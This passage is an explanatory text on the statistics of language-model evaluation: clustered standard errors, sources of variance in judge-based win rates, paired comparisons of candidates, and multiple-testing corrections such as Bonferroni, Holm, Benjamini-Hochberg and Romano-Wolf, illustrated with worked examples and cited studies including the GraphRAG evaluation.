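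The formula gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points for the 1,000 judgements above, instead of 1.6, when each prompt is a cluster. This matches the t-test on the prompt averages. An evaluator with repeated judgements and several prompts per document should cluster by document, which accounts for both kinds of dependence.

Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks with related questions.

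| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

A ratio of 3.05 means a design effect of about 9.3, so DROP's 9,622 questions gave about as much information as roughly 1,030 independent ones. Clustering made little difference on RACE-H, which is also a reading test, so an evaluator can't guess the size of the correction from the type of benchmark. These scores measure accuracy, and win rates on the same questions could be more or less correlated.

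Paraphrases need the same treatment. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested models with 30 questions in six wordings each. He counted the questions, not the 180 wordings, as independent, and resampled whole questions to compute intervals. He checked the method by comparing two samples of answers from the same model, where the true difference is zero. On one set of questions, the 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 such comparisons, which matches the expected 5%. Evaluators can run the same check to see whether their choice of unit gives too many false positives.

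### Too few sources

Clustered standard errors work badly when there are few clusters, because the data then show little about how much clusters vary. Qiu (2026) measured this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many maths problems from each of its templates. One small model answered repeated selections of 100 problems. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With only 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still below the intended 95%.

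Qiu estimates $\rho$ from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier systems' results, and multiplies the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. On GSM-Symbolic, where $\rho$ was about 0.74, this raised coverage to at least 93%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, $\rho$ was only about 0.04, and the widened intervals covered the true value 94% to 95% of the time. That held even when all 40 tasks came from one repository, which makes resampling repositories useless.

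The textbook design effect was less accurate at predicting how much the standard deviation would grow. It predicted a factor of 2.8 for 10 templates instead of 100, but the measured factor was 3.5. The 100-template selections used a large share of the available templates, so they varied less from one another than the formula assumes. Correcting for this made the prediction almost exact.

Qiu also warns that a good fit doesn't prove that shared sources cause the variation. On another maths benchmark, the formula fitted well because some selections contained harder subjects than others, and fixing the mix of subjects and difficulty levels removed the problem. An evaluator should therefore fix the mix first, then spread the prompts over as many sources as possible.

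### Prompts, sampled answers and judge calls

Even with independent prompts, a win rate varies for three reasons. Some prompts suit the candidate better than others. Each system may write a better or worse answer on a given attempt. The judge may also vary between calls on the same answers. If an evaluator uses $n$ prompts, $K$ fresh pairs of answers per prompt and $m$ judge calls per pair, the variance of the win rate is

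$$\text{Var}(w) = \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{nK} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{nKm}$$

where $\sigma_P^2$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_J^2$ are the variances due to prompts, answers and judge calls. Only more prompts reduce all three terms.

Suppose the three variances are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. Two judgements of the same answers then have a correlation of $0.20/0.25 = 0.8$, as in the earlier example. The table shows three ways to allocate 1,000 judge calls.

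| Prompts | Answer pairs per prompt | Judge calls per pair | Standard error | z-statistic for a 54% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 3.2 points | 1.23 |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 points | 1.57 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 points | 2.53 |

New answers cost more than new judge calls because both systems have to generate them. But an evaluator who can't get more prompts should usually spend the money on new answers.

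Published measurements mostly agree that much of the variation comes from randomness in the models' answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models on questions with known answers and found that sampled answers typically caused more variation than questions did. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models must be about 8 points to be significant in a paired test with one answer per problem. Averaging over many answers reduces this threshold to 2 to 4 points. Kaplan found that his automated scorer caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in his comparisons, and the models' randomness caused most of the rest. Neither study measured pairwise win rates, so an evaluator should run a small pilot with several answers and several judge calls per prompt before deciding what to repeat.

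Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove variation between attempts, although doing so makes a model's output nearly repeatable. In his example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At zero temperature, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. This removes the variation between attempts but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging over attempts can't reduce the variance between questions. A judge at zero temperature poses a similar problem, because it may give five identical verdicts even when its preference is almost evenly balanced.

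### What shared randomness does to a win rate

Sampled answers can affect a win rate as well as its precision. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) made models share the random numbers they use to choose each word. Two identical models then give identical answers, so neither can win by luck.

Suppose one system gives a good answer 90% of the time and the other 80%, and the judge declares a tie when both answers are good or both are bad. If the systems sample independently, the better one wins 18% of comparisons, loses 8% and ties 74%. If they share random numbers, it wins 10%, loses none and ties 90%. Sharing random numbers therefore raises the better system's win rate among decided comparisons from 69% to 100%, but counting ties as half-wins gives 55% in both cases.

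In the experiment, six Llama models answered 500 prompts with ten random seeds, and GPT-4o judged the answers. With independent sampling, the largest model and a compressed copy of it had average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%, too close for the researchers to separate. With shared random numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the largest model alone ranked first. The rates fell partly because ties count as non-wins. The paper also gives a theoretical example with three models in which sharing random numbers changes the ranking, but the change disappears if ties count as half-wins.

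The paper's intervals, about 0.2 points either side, are also too narrow to apply to new prompts. With 500 prompts, intervals that narrow would require the models' win rates on individual prompts to have a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. The intervals mainly reflect how much the overall win rates would vary if the models answered the same 500 prompts again.

### Which population the result covers

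A standard error accounts only for the sources of variation included in its calculation. Each row of the table adds one source to those in the rows above it.

| Variation included | Claim that it supports |
|---|---|
| Judge calls | This judge prefers these particular answers |
| Sampled answers | This judge prefers the candidate's answers to these prompts |
| Prompts | The preference extends to other prompts from the same sources |
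| Sources | The preference extends to other documents, templates or repositories |
| Judges and judge instructions | The preference extends to other judges and wordings |

When an evaluator draws prompts at random and judges one pair of answers per prompt, each result already includes the kinds of variation in the first three rows. Rerunning the same prompts and measuring the spread of the totals captures only the first two. Wang considers that enough only when the goal is to measure performance on those particular questions, as in a driving test with a published list of questions.

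The last row needs more than one judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate 141 responses for safety under several wordings of the instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall result, and the judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions and repeated calls to the same judge each contributed less than 0.5%. In this study and a second one, on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included these sources of variation.

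More prompts can't solve this problem. Messing also had three judges compare answers from Chatbot Arena under five wordings, and treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. He then built ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and wording. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000, because the intervals narrowed around the average for that one combination.

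The design effect explains why. If all the judgements share an influence that gives any two of them a correlation of 0.01, then 2,000 judgements are worth about 95 independent ones, and no number is worth more than 100. Lee derives the number of judgements needed to match $n_0$ independent ones when all of them share a correlation $\rho$:

$$n = \frac{n_0(1-\rho)}{1 - n_0\rho}$$

To match 186 independent judgements takes about 228 if $\rho$ is 0.001, and is impossible if $\rho$ is 0.01.

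The narrow interval is still correct for the judge and wording that produced it, so an evaluator who names the judge and claims nothing about other judges doesn't need Messing's correction. Three judges are very few for estimating how much judges in general vary, so his wider intervals are best read as a rough allowance for that variation.

### Comparing two candidates with the same baseline

Suppose two candidates, A and B, are each compared with the same baseline on the same 200 prompts. A wins 116 comparisons, which is significantly more than half (exact p = 0.028), while B wins 112, which is not (p = 0.10). These results don't establish that A is better than B, because neither p-value measures the four-win difference between them.

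The right test uses the difference between the candidates' scores on each prompt, $d_i = a_i - b_i$, where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are A's and B's scores against the baseline. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With one judgement per prompt and no ties, the exact McNemar test applies, because only the prompts where one candidate beat the baseline and the other lost affect the result.

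| | Both beat the baseline | Only A does | Only B does | Neither does | p-value for A against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins 116, B wins 112 | 82 | 34 | 30 | 54 | 0.71 |
| A wins 106, B wins 94 | 86 | 20 | 8 | 86 | 0.036 |

The second row shows the opposite situation. Neither 106 nor 94 wins differs significantly from 100 (p = 0.44 for each), but the two candidates differ significantly from each other. They get the same result on 172 of the 200 prompts, and A does better on 20 of the other 28. Separate tests against the baseline can't detect this difference because they don't account for the same prompts being easy or hard for both candidates.

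If the evaluator runs the judge several times on each prompt, they should average each candidate's scores by prompt, subtract one candidate's averages from the other's, and then use a t-test or random sign flips on the differences. If prompts share documents, Miller's clustered formula also works on the differences.

Wang points out that giving each system one error bar against a shared reference necessarily loses information. Two similar candidates may both differ greatly from the baseline but hardly at all from each other, so the uncertainty in their separate win rates can be much larger than the uncertainty in the gap between them. Publishing the verdict for each prompt lets readers test any pair of candidates. But if the choice is between A and B, it is better to have the judge compare their answers directly, because even the paired test can't distinguish them on the 82 prompts in the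 first row where both beat the baseline.

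## Procedures for correcting several tests

Suppose a judge compares a candidate with its baseline on four criteria (comprehensiveness, accuracy, clarity and directness) in three settings (news, medical and legal questions). That gives 12 win rates to test. If every true win rate is 50%, each test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{12} = 0.46$.

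Suppose the judge compares responses to 200 prompts in each of 12 settings and never declares a tie. The candidate's win counts, from highest to lowest, are 130, 125, 120, 119, 118, 116, 115, 112, 108, 104, 99 and 95. Seven of these are significant at the 5% level, because the z-test requires at least 114 wins. If all 12 null hypotheses were true, there would be only 0.6 false positives on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven results. It could easily explain one or two of them, though, and the uncorrected p-values don't account for the number of tests.

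### Two error rates

Let $m$ be the number of tests in the family and $m_0$ the number of true null hypotheses among them. Let $R$ be the number of rejections and $V$ the number of false ones. The evaluator sees $R$ but never $V$. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection:

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1)$$

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, where the share counts as zero if there are no rejections:

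$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

If all the null hypotheses are true, any rejections are all false, so the share of false rejections is 1 whenever there is a rejection. The false discovery rate then equals the family-wise error rate. If some null hypotheses are false, the false discovery rate is the same or lower. For example, one false rejection among ten counts as 1 towards the family-wise error rate but as 0.1 towards the false discovery rate.

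Controlling the family-wise error rate is appropriate when a single false rejection would invalidate the claim. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, give the example of testing several new treatments against a standard one, where doctors will adopt one of the treatments that appear better. The same reasoning applies to a team that tests eight new models against its current one and will deploy one of those that appear better. It also applies to a researcher who wants to report as a finding that the candidate model is clearer on medical questions.

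The false discovery rate, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced, is suitable when a few false positives are acceptable. One of their examples is screening chemicals for possible drugs, where a second round of experiments will catch the false leads. Trying 50 prompt wordings and retesting the promising ones on new questions is similar. Benjamini and Hochberg also suggest using the false discovery rate for an overall decision based on many outcomes, because a few errors among many reported benefits needn't change the decision.

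A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over repeated evaluations, and it applies to the whole list of significant results. An individual result can have a higher or lower chance of being false, and the results that barely made the list are the most likely to be false.

### Bonferroni and Šidák

The Bonferroni procedure divides the significance level $\alpha$ by the number of tests $m$ and rejects every null hypothesis with $p_i \le \alpha/m$. With 12 tests and a level of 0.05, the threshold is 0.00417. Only the results with 130 and 125 wins meet it.

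The proof is short. A false rejection happens only if at least one of the $m_0$ true null hypotheses has a p-value at or below $\alpha/m$. The probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality), and a true null hypothesis has a p-value at or below $x$ with probability at most $x$. So

$$P(V \ge 1) \le \sum_{\text{true nulls}} P\left(p_i \le \frac{\alpha}{m}\right) \le m_0\,\frac{\alpha}{m} \le \alpha$$

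The proof does not require the tests to be independent, so the guarantee holds however they depend on one another. It also holds whichever null hypotheses are true, which statisticians call strong control. A procedure with only weak control keeps the family-wise rate at or below $\alpha$ when all the null hypotheses are true, but the rate may exceed $\alpha$ when some are false.

The Šidák procedure uses the threshold that would make the family-wise rate exactly $\alpha$ for independent tests when all the null hypotheses are true. Solving $1 - (1-a)^m = \alpha$ gives

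$$a = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/m}$$

For 12 tests, Šidák's threshold is 0.00427, barely above Bonferroni's 0.00417, and the same two results pass. Šidák's method is guaranteed to control the family-wise error rate if the tests are independent, or if they are two-sided and their z-statistics are jointly normal, whatever their correlations. Bonferroni needs neither condition and is only slightly stricter, so Šidák's threshold is rarely worth the extra explanation.

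### Holm

The procedure of Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, starts with Bonferroni's threshold and relaxes it after each rejection:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$.
2. Compare $p_{(1)}$ with $\alpha/m$, then $p_{(2)}$ with $\alpha/(m-1)$, then $p_{(3)}$ with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
3. Reject each null hypothesis whose p-value is at or below its threshold. At the first p-value above its threshold, stop and reject nothing more.

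The table shows each procedure's thresholds for the 12 win counts, using p-values from the z-test. A threshold is bold where the procedure rejects the hypothesis that the true win rate is 50%.

| Wins in 200 | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.00002 | **0.0042** | **0.0042** | **0.0042** |
| 125 | 0.0004 | **0.0042** | **0.0045** | **0.0083** |
| 120 | 0.0047 | 0.0042 | **0.0050** | **0.0125** |
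| 119 | 0.0072 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | **0.0167** |
| 118 | 0.0109 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | **0.0208** |
| 116 | 0.0237 | 0.0042 | 0.0071 | **0.0250** |
| 115 | 0.0339 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.0292 |
| 112 | 0.0897 | 0.0042 | 0.0100 | 0.0333 |
| 108 | 0.258 | 0.0042 | 0.0125 | 0.0375 |
| 95 | 0.480 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 | 0.0417 |
| 104 | 0.572 | 0.0042 | 0.0250 | 0.0458 |
| 99 | 0.888 | 0.0042 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

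Holm's procedure takes the tests in order of p-value, smallest first, so 95 wins comes before 104. It rejects one more null hypothesis than Bonferroni, the one for 120 wins, because it has already rejected two others by that point, which raises the threshold to 0.05/10.

Like Bonferroni's procedure, Holm's keeps the family-wise error rate at or below $\alpha$ under any dependence between the tests. When it first rejects a true null hypothesis, all $m_0$ true null hypotheses still remain, so the threshold for that rejection is at most $\alpha/m_0$. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the $m_0$ true null hypotheses to have a p-value at or below $\alpha/m_0$. By Boole's inequality, the probability of that is at most $m_0 \times \alpha/m_0 = \alpha$.

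Holm's procedure rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, and its advantage grows with the number of large effects. Holm gives an example with ten independent one-sided tests: four true null hypotheses, four huge effects and two moderate ones. Bonferroni finds both moderate effects 44% of the time, and Holm's procedure 57%. If only one or two of many tests have real effects, Holm's thresholds stay close to Bonferroni's. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which looks for biases that arise only from combinations of personal attributes, found almost the same effects with either correction.

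### Benjamini-Hochberg

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level $q$:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $p_{(k)} \le kq/m$.
3. Reject the null hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values.

In the example, the sixth p-value is 0.0237, below its threshold of 0.0250. The seventh is 0.0339, above its threshold of 0.0292, and the later ones exceed theirs by even more, so the procedure rejects six null hypotheses.

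The thresholds come from a rough estimate of the share of rejections that are false. If all 12 null hypotheses were true, a cutoff of 0.0237 would produce $12 \times 0.0237 = 0.28$ false rejections on average. This cutoff gives six rejections here, so the estimated share is 4.7%. Raising the cutoff to 0.0339 gives seven rejections but increases the expected number of false ones to 0.41, a share of 5.8%. The procedure rejects as many hypotheses as it can while keeping the estimated share at or below 5%.

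Because the procedure searches for the largest $k$, it can reject a null hypothesis even when that test's p-value is above its own threshold. Suppose two tests have p-values of 0.040 and 0.045. The first is above its threshold of 0.025, but the second is below its threshold of 0.05, so the procedure rejects both null hypotheses. Holm rejects neither, because it stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

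Benjamini and Hochberg proved that for independent tests the false discovery rate is at most $(m_0/m)q$. The guarantee also holds under some forms of positive dependence, but not under every form of dependence. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version extends it to any dependence by dividing every threshold by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$, which is 3.10 for 12 tests. Here, that leaves only two of the six rejections.

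Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate their procedure with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The Bonferroni correction leaves three significant differences, all in allergic reactions or bleeding. Their procedure adds a fourth, lower mortality, with a p-value of 0.0095 against a threshold of 0.0133. They conclude that the claim about mortality has adequate support. That seems too generous, because mortality is by far the most important of the four results and has the weakest evidence. A doctor wants to know whether the claim about mortality is wrong, but the procedure only limits the expected share of false positives among all the significant results.

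Another weakness is that easy tests make the thresholds for the others more lenient. If the evaluator adds four comparisons with a much weaker model to the 12 tests, all four are significant. The result with 115 wins then ranks eleventh of 16, with a threshold of 0.0344, and becomes significant although its data are unchanged. Under Holm, an easy extra test can't help the others like this, because the test it adds to the count is removed once its null hypothesis is rejected.

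### Adjusted p-values

Comparing each p-value with a different threshold is awkward to report. Most software instead adjusts the p-values so that readers can compare all of them with 0.05. An adjusted p-value is the smallest level at which the procedure would reject that null hypothesis. For Bonferroni it is $\min(1, m\,p_i)$. For the other two procedures it is

$$\tilde{p}^{\,\text{Holm}}_{(i)} = \max_{j \le i}\,\min\bigl(1,\,(m-j+1)\,p_{(j)}\bigr) \qquad \tilde{p}^{\,\text{BH}}_{(i)} = \min_{j \ge i}\,\frac{m\,p_{(j)}}{j}$$

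| Wins in 200 | Unadjusted | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.00002 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 125 | 0.0004 | 0.0049 | 0.0045 | 0.0024 |
| 120 | 0.0047 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| 119 | 0.0072 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.022 |
| 118 | 0.0109 | 0.131 | 0.087 | 0.026 |
| 116 | 0.0237 | 0.284 | 0.166 | 0.047 |
| 115 | 0.0339 | 0.407 | 0.203 | 0.058 |
| 112 | 0.0897 | 1 | 0.448 | 0.135 |

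The other four results have adjusted values of 1 under Bonferroni and Holm, and of at least 0.34 under Benjamini-Hochberg.

The two narrowest rejections, 120 wins under Holm and 116 under Benjamini-Hochberg, pass only because the z-test approximates their p-values. Their exact p-values are 0.0057 and 0.028, both above the thresholds. With exact tests, Holm rejects two null hypotheses instead of three, and Benjamini-Hochberg rejects five instead of six. The proofs for both procedures assume valid p-values, so exact tests are safer for borderline results.

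The maximum in Holm's formula prevents a result from having a smaller adjusted p-value than a stronger result, but it can also produce ties. In the *evalci* re-analysis of nine models, three gaps between neighbouring ranks all have a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.065 across 36 comparisons, a tie that *evalci* attributes to this rule. The other 33 comparisons have smaller p-values, so Holm multiplies the last three by 3, 2 and 1. The first of those three must have had an unadjusted p-value of about 0.022, and the second can't have been above 0.033. At least two of the three gaps would therefore have been significant without correction.

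A correction can change the conclusion of a model comparison, as it does in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (Zhong, Wang and Zhang, 2026). Two model judges scored summaries from three OpenAI models for accuracy, completeness and coverage, and the researchers counted which model in each pair scored higher on each meeting. They applied exact sign tests to the wins and losses, with Holm's correction for the three pairs within each measure. GPT-4.1 mini beat GPT-5.1 on accuracy in 69 meetings and lost in 43. The unadjusted p-value is 0.018, but Holm's correction multiplies it by three, which raises it to 0.053, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

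Applying Holm to all nine comparisons at once would have given the same 0.053. The six comparisons on completeness and coverage were extremely lopsided (109 meetings to 3 in one case), so Holm would reject those first and then multiply the accuracy p-value by three, as before. Bonferroni would multiply it by nine and give 0.16.

The result of a correction also depends on the test that supplies the p-values. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* applied Holm's correction to 27 comparisons between a specialised decision model and language model judges. Four differences remained significant with bootstrap p-values. One was a lead for Gemini on a dialogue dataset, but its adjusted p-value was 0.19 when the p-values came from a test on individual pairs. *LLM GerryMandering* found that Benjamini-Hochberg detected more of the effects planted in its test data than Bonferroni did, but a much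 smaller share of its detections were real. The paper attributes this to the more lenient error rate that Benjamini-Hochberg controls. However, with valid p-values and a 5% level, the share of detections that are false should average no more than 5%, so the p-values may also have been too small.

When p-values come from random sign flips or resampling, the evaluator needs enough repetitions to reach p-values below the corrected threshold. The smallest p-value that 200 sign flips can give is $1/201 = 0.00498$, which is above Bonferroni's threshold for 12 tests, so no result could be significant, however large the difference. Using 10,000 flips avoids the problem.

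### The cost in power

With 12 tests, Bonferroni raises the critical z-statistic from 1.96 to 2.87. With 200 pairwise comparisons per test, the smallest significant win rate rises from about 57% to about 60%, or from 114 wins to 121 in whole numbers. The table shows how the correction's effect grows with the number of tests. The last column gives the sample size needed for 80% power to detect a small difference, relative to the size needed for a single test.

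| Tests | Critical z-statistic | Wins needed in 200 | Power if the true win rate is 60% | Relative sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 114 | 83% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.39 | 117 | 69% | 1.33 |
| 12 | 2.87 | 121 | 47% | 1.75 |
| 40 | 3.23 | 123 | 36% | 2.11 |
| 100 | 3.48 | 125 | 26% | 2.38 |

Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% power takes 194 comparisons for a single test and about 340 for each of 12 corrected tests. An evaluator who collects only 194 comparisons per test and then corrects for 12 tests will miss more than half of the differences of this size.

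The number of comparisons needed rises slowly after the first few tests. Going from 1 test to 12 requires 75% more comparisons, while going from 12 to 100 requires only 36% more. Kotawala recommends putting the corrected significance level into the sample size formula whenever a leaderboard displays many pairs at once. For the 40 model pairs in that study, Bonferroni roughly doubles the number of questions each pair needs. Holm's procedure usually needs fewer questions than Bonferroni, but how many fewer depends on how many other null hypotheses it rejects, so planning with Bonferroni's threshold is safer.

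### Why verdicts on several criteria are correlated

The 46% at the start was calculated by assuming that the tests are independent. That assumption is reasonable for settings with different prompts, but not for four criteria that a judge applies to the same answers. An answer based on a misreading of the question will probably lose on accuracy, comprehensiveness and clarity. The judge's general impression of an answer may also influence its verdict on every criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect.

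*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured both influences in essay scoring. The average correlation between a judge's scores on different traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. Trained human raters had similar correlations on one set of essays (0.54 to 0.74). According to the study, such correlations mostly reflect essays that really are good or bad on several traits at once. After a statistical adjustment for the essays' overall quality, the judges' average correlation was 0.26. The adjusted correlation is a better measure of the halo effect, but it varied greatly with the details of the adjustment.

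The cause of the correlation doesn't matter when correcting the tests. Win-or-lose verdicts are less correlated than the scores they are based on. If the differences in score on two criteria have a correlation of 0.7 and follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the verdicts have a correlation of about 0.49.

Bonferroni remains valid when tests are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary. In the extreme case where the four criteria always give the same verdict, the 12 tests amount to three tests, each repeated four times. Without correction, the chance of at least one false positive would then be 14%, instead of the 46% for 12 independent tests. Bonferroni would reduce it to 1.2%, although the evaluator was willing to accept 5%.

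For 100 one-sided tests with equal correlations, Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0005 whatever the correlation. Clarke, Romano and Wolf (2020), in *The Romano–Wolf multiple-hypothesis correction in Stata*, calculated that a threshold of 0.0006 would be enough to control the family-wise error rate at a correlation of 0.25, 0.0012 at 0.5, 0.0032 at 0.75 and 0.0149 at 0.95. Ignoring weak correlation therefore loses little power.

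### The Romano-Wolf procedure

An evaluator can't look up the right threshold in a table, because the correlations are unknown and differ from pair to pair. The Romano-Wolf procedure gets around this by resampling the data. Romano and Wolf (2016), in *Efficient computation of adjusted p-values for resampling-based stepdown multiple testing*, give the steps for adjusted p-values, which work like this for win rates:

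1. For each test, divide the distance of the win rate from 50% by its standard error, $t_i = |w_i - 0.5|/\text{SE}_i$. Sort the tests from the largest $t_i$ to the smallest.
2. Draw 200 prompts at random with replacement from each setting, keeping all four verdicts for a prompt together. For each test, compute $t_i^* = |w_i^* - w_i|/\text{SE}_i^*$ from the resampled verdicts.
3. Record the largest of the 12 values of $t_i^*$. Repeat the resampling $M$ times, for example 10,000.
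4. The adjusted p-value for the strongest result is $(B + 1)/(M + 1)$, where $B$ is the number of resamples in which the largest $t_i^*$ was at least as large as the strongest result's $t_i$.
5. For the second-strongest result, leave out the strongest test, take the largest of the other 11 values in each resample, and calculate the p-value in the same way. Continue down the list. If an adjusted p-value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match.

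Step 2 measures distance from the observed win rate $w_i$ rather than 50%, so the resamples show how far each win rate typically varies by chance. Keeping each prompt's verdicts together preserves their correlation. If the criteria rise and fall together, the largest of the 12 values behaves more like the largest of a few, so it is smaller and easier to exceed. Without the last part of step 5, the weakest result would get no correction, as Romano and Wolf point out. If several prompts share a document, the evaluator should resample whole documents, and if the settings share prompts, the evaluator should also keep each prompt's verdicts together across settings.

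In the 12-test example, the critical value for the first step would be about 2.86 if the criteria were independent, requiring 121 wins, and 2.39 if they always agreed, requiring 117. With positively correlated criteria, the first step would typically require between 117 and 121 wins. Five of the results have at least 117 wins and two have at least 121, so accounting for the correlation could change which results are significant.

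Clarke and colleagues compared the procedure with Holm's in simulations of ten outcomes with 100 observations each. The table gives the family-wise error rate when no effects were real and the share of real effects found when half were real, both at the 5% level.

| Correlation between outcomes | Error rate, no correction | Error rate, Holm | Error rate, Romano-Wolf | Real effects found, Holm | Real effects found, Romano-Wolf |
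|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.6% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 32.4% | 37.3% |
| 0.25 | 36.5% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 32.5% | 38.2% |
| 0.5 | 28.1% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 32.5% | 40.1% |
| 0.75 | 19.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 34.0% | 46.9% |

Romano-Wolf's error rate stays close to 5% at every correlation, while Holm's falls as the correlation rises. Romano-Wolf's power is 13 percentage points higher than Holm's at a correlation of 0.75. It is about 5 points higher even with no correlation, so not all of the advantage comes from using the dependence between tests.

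Romano-Wolf's guarantee is only approximate, because it depends on the resamples representing the population well. Holm's procedure with exact binomial p-values avoids this problem at any sample size. Arawjo, whose software uses Romano-Wolf by default for several comparisons, recommends it only for 30 or more items. With a few hundred prompts and several criteria per answer, Romano-Wolf seems well worth the extra code.

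### Correcting the intervals

If the p-values are corrected but the intervals stay at 95%, the two can disagree about whether a win rate differs from 50%. With 12 independent 95% intervals, the chance that all of them contain their true win rates is only 54%. Simultaneous intervals raise this chance to about 95%. The Bonferroni version gives each interval a confidence level of $1 - 0.05/12$, or 99.58%, so 2.87 replaces 1.96 in the Wilson formula.

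| Wins in 200 | Ordinary 95% interval | Simultaneous interval for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 58.2% to 71.3% | 54.9% to 73.9% |
| 125 | 55.6% to 68.9% | 52.4% to 71.6% |
| 120 | 53.1% to 66.5% | 49.9% to 69.3% |
| 116 | 51.1% to 64.6% | 47.9% to 67.5% |

The simultaneous interval for 120 wins includes 50%, although Holm's procedure rejects 50% for this result. The two are consistent because the interval matches Bonferroni's test, while Holm's procedure relaxes its threshold for one result after rejecting others. Holm explains that this advantage disappears when the same tests are used to build intervals. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which uses both corrections to choose rules for automated evaluation, treats a Holm rejection as a decision within a family and not as a confidence bound for one candidate. An evaluator who reports Holm-adjusted p-values should label the intervals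 as Bonferroni intervals and expect them to disagree occasionally with the p-values.

Romano-Wolf resampling can also give narrower simultaneous intervals than Bonferroni. The evaluator finds the largest $t_i^*$ among the 12 tests in each resample, takes the 95th percentile of these maxima, and uses it in place of 1.96 in $w_i \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}_i$. If the criteria are strongly correlated, this multiplier is smaller than Bonferroni's 2.87.

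For results chosen by Benjamini-Hochberg, the matching goal is to limit the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true win rates. If the procedure rejects $k$ of $m$ null hypotheses, each reported interval needs a confidence level of $1 - kq/m$, which is 97.5% for six rejections among 12 tests. The interval for 116 wins then runs from 50.1% to 65.5%, which excludes 50%, in agreement with the test.

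## Which tests to correct together

A corrected p-value depends on the family, which is the set of tests corrected together, and researchers define families very differently. In Microsoft's evaluation of the GraphRAG system, one test has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.0045. Holm's procedure raises it to 0.036 if the family is the 15 tests on the same criterion and dataset, but to 0.29 if it includes all 120 tests in the evaluation.

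### The GraphRAG evaluation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions about a collection of documents too large to read at once. An ordinary RAG system finds the passages most similar to the question and gives them to the model. This works poorly for questions about the whole collection, such as what its main themes are. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh et al., 2024) introduced GraphRAG for such questions. A model extracts people, organisations and other entities from the documents, along with the relationships between them. An algorithm sorts the entities into closely related groups, and the model summarises each group. To answer a question, the model drafts partial answers from the summaries and combines them.

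The evaluation compared six systems. Four were versions of GraphRAG, from C0, which uses a few broad summaries, to C3, which uses many detailed ones. The fifth summarised the source texts without a graph, and the sixth was ordinary RAG. Six systems form 15 pairs, and a model judge compared each pair on four criteria and two datasets (podcast transcripts and news articles), giving 120 tests. In each test, the judge compared the two systems' answers to 125 questions, five times per question. The researchers scored a win as 100, a tie as 50 and a loss as 0, and averaged the five scores for each question. They applied Wilcoxon signed-rank tests to these averages, with Holm's correction.

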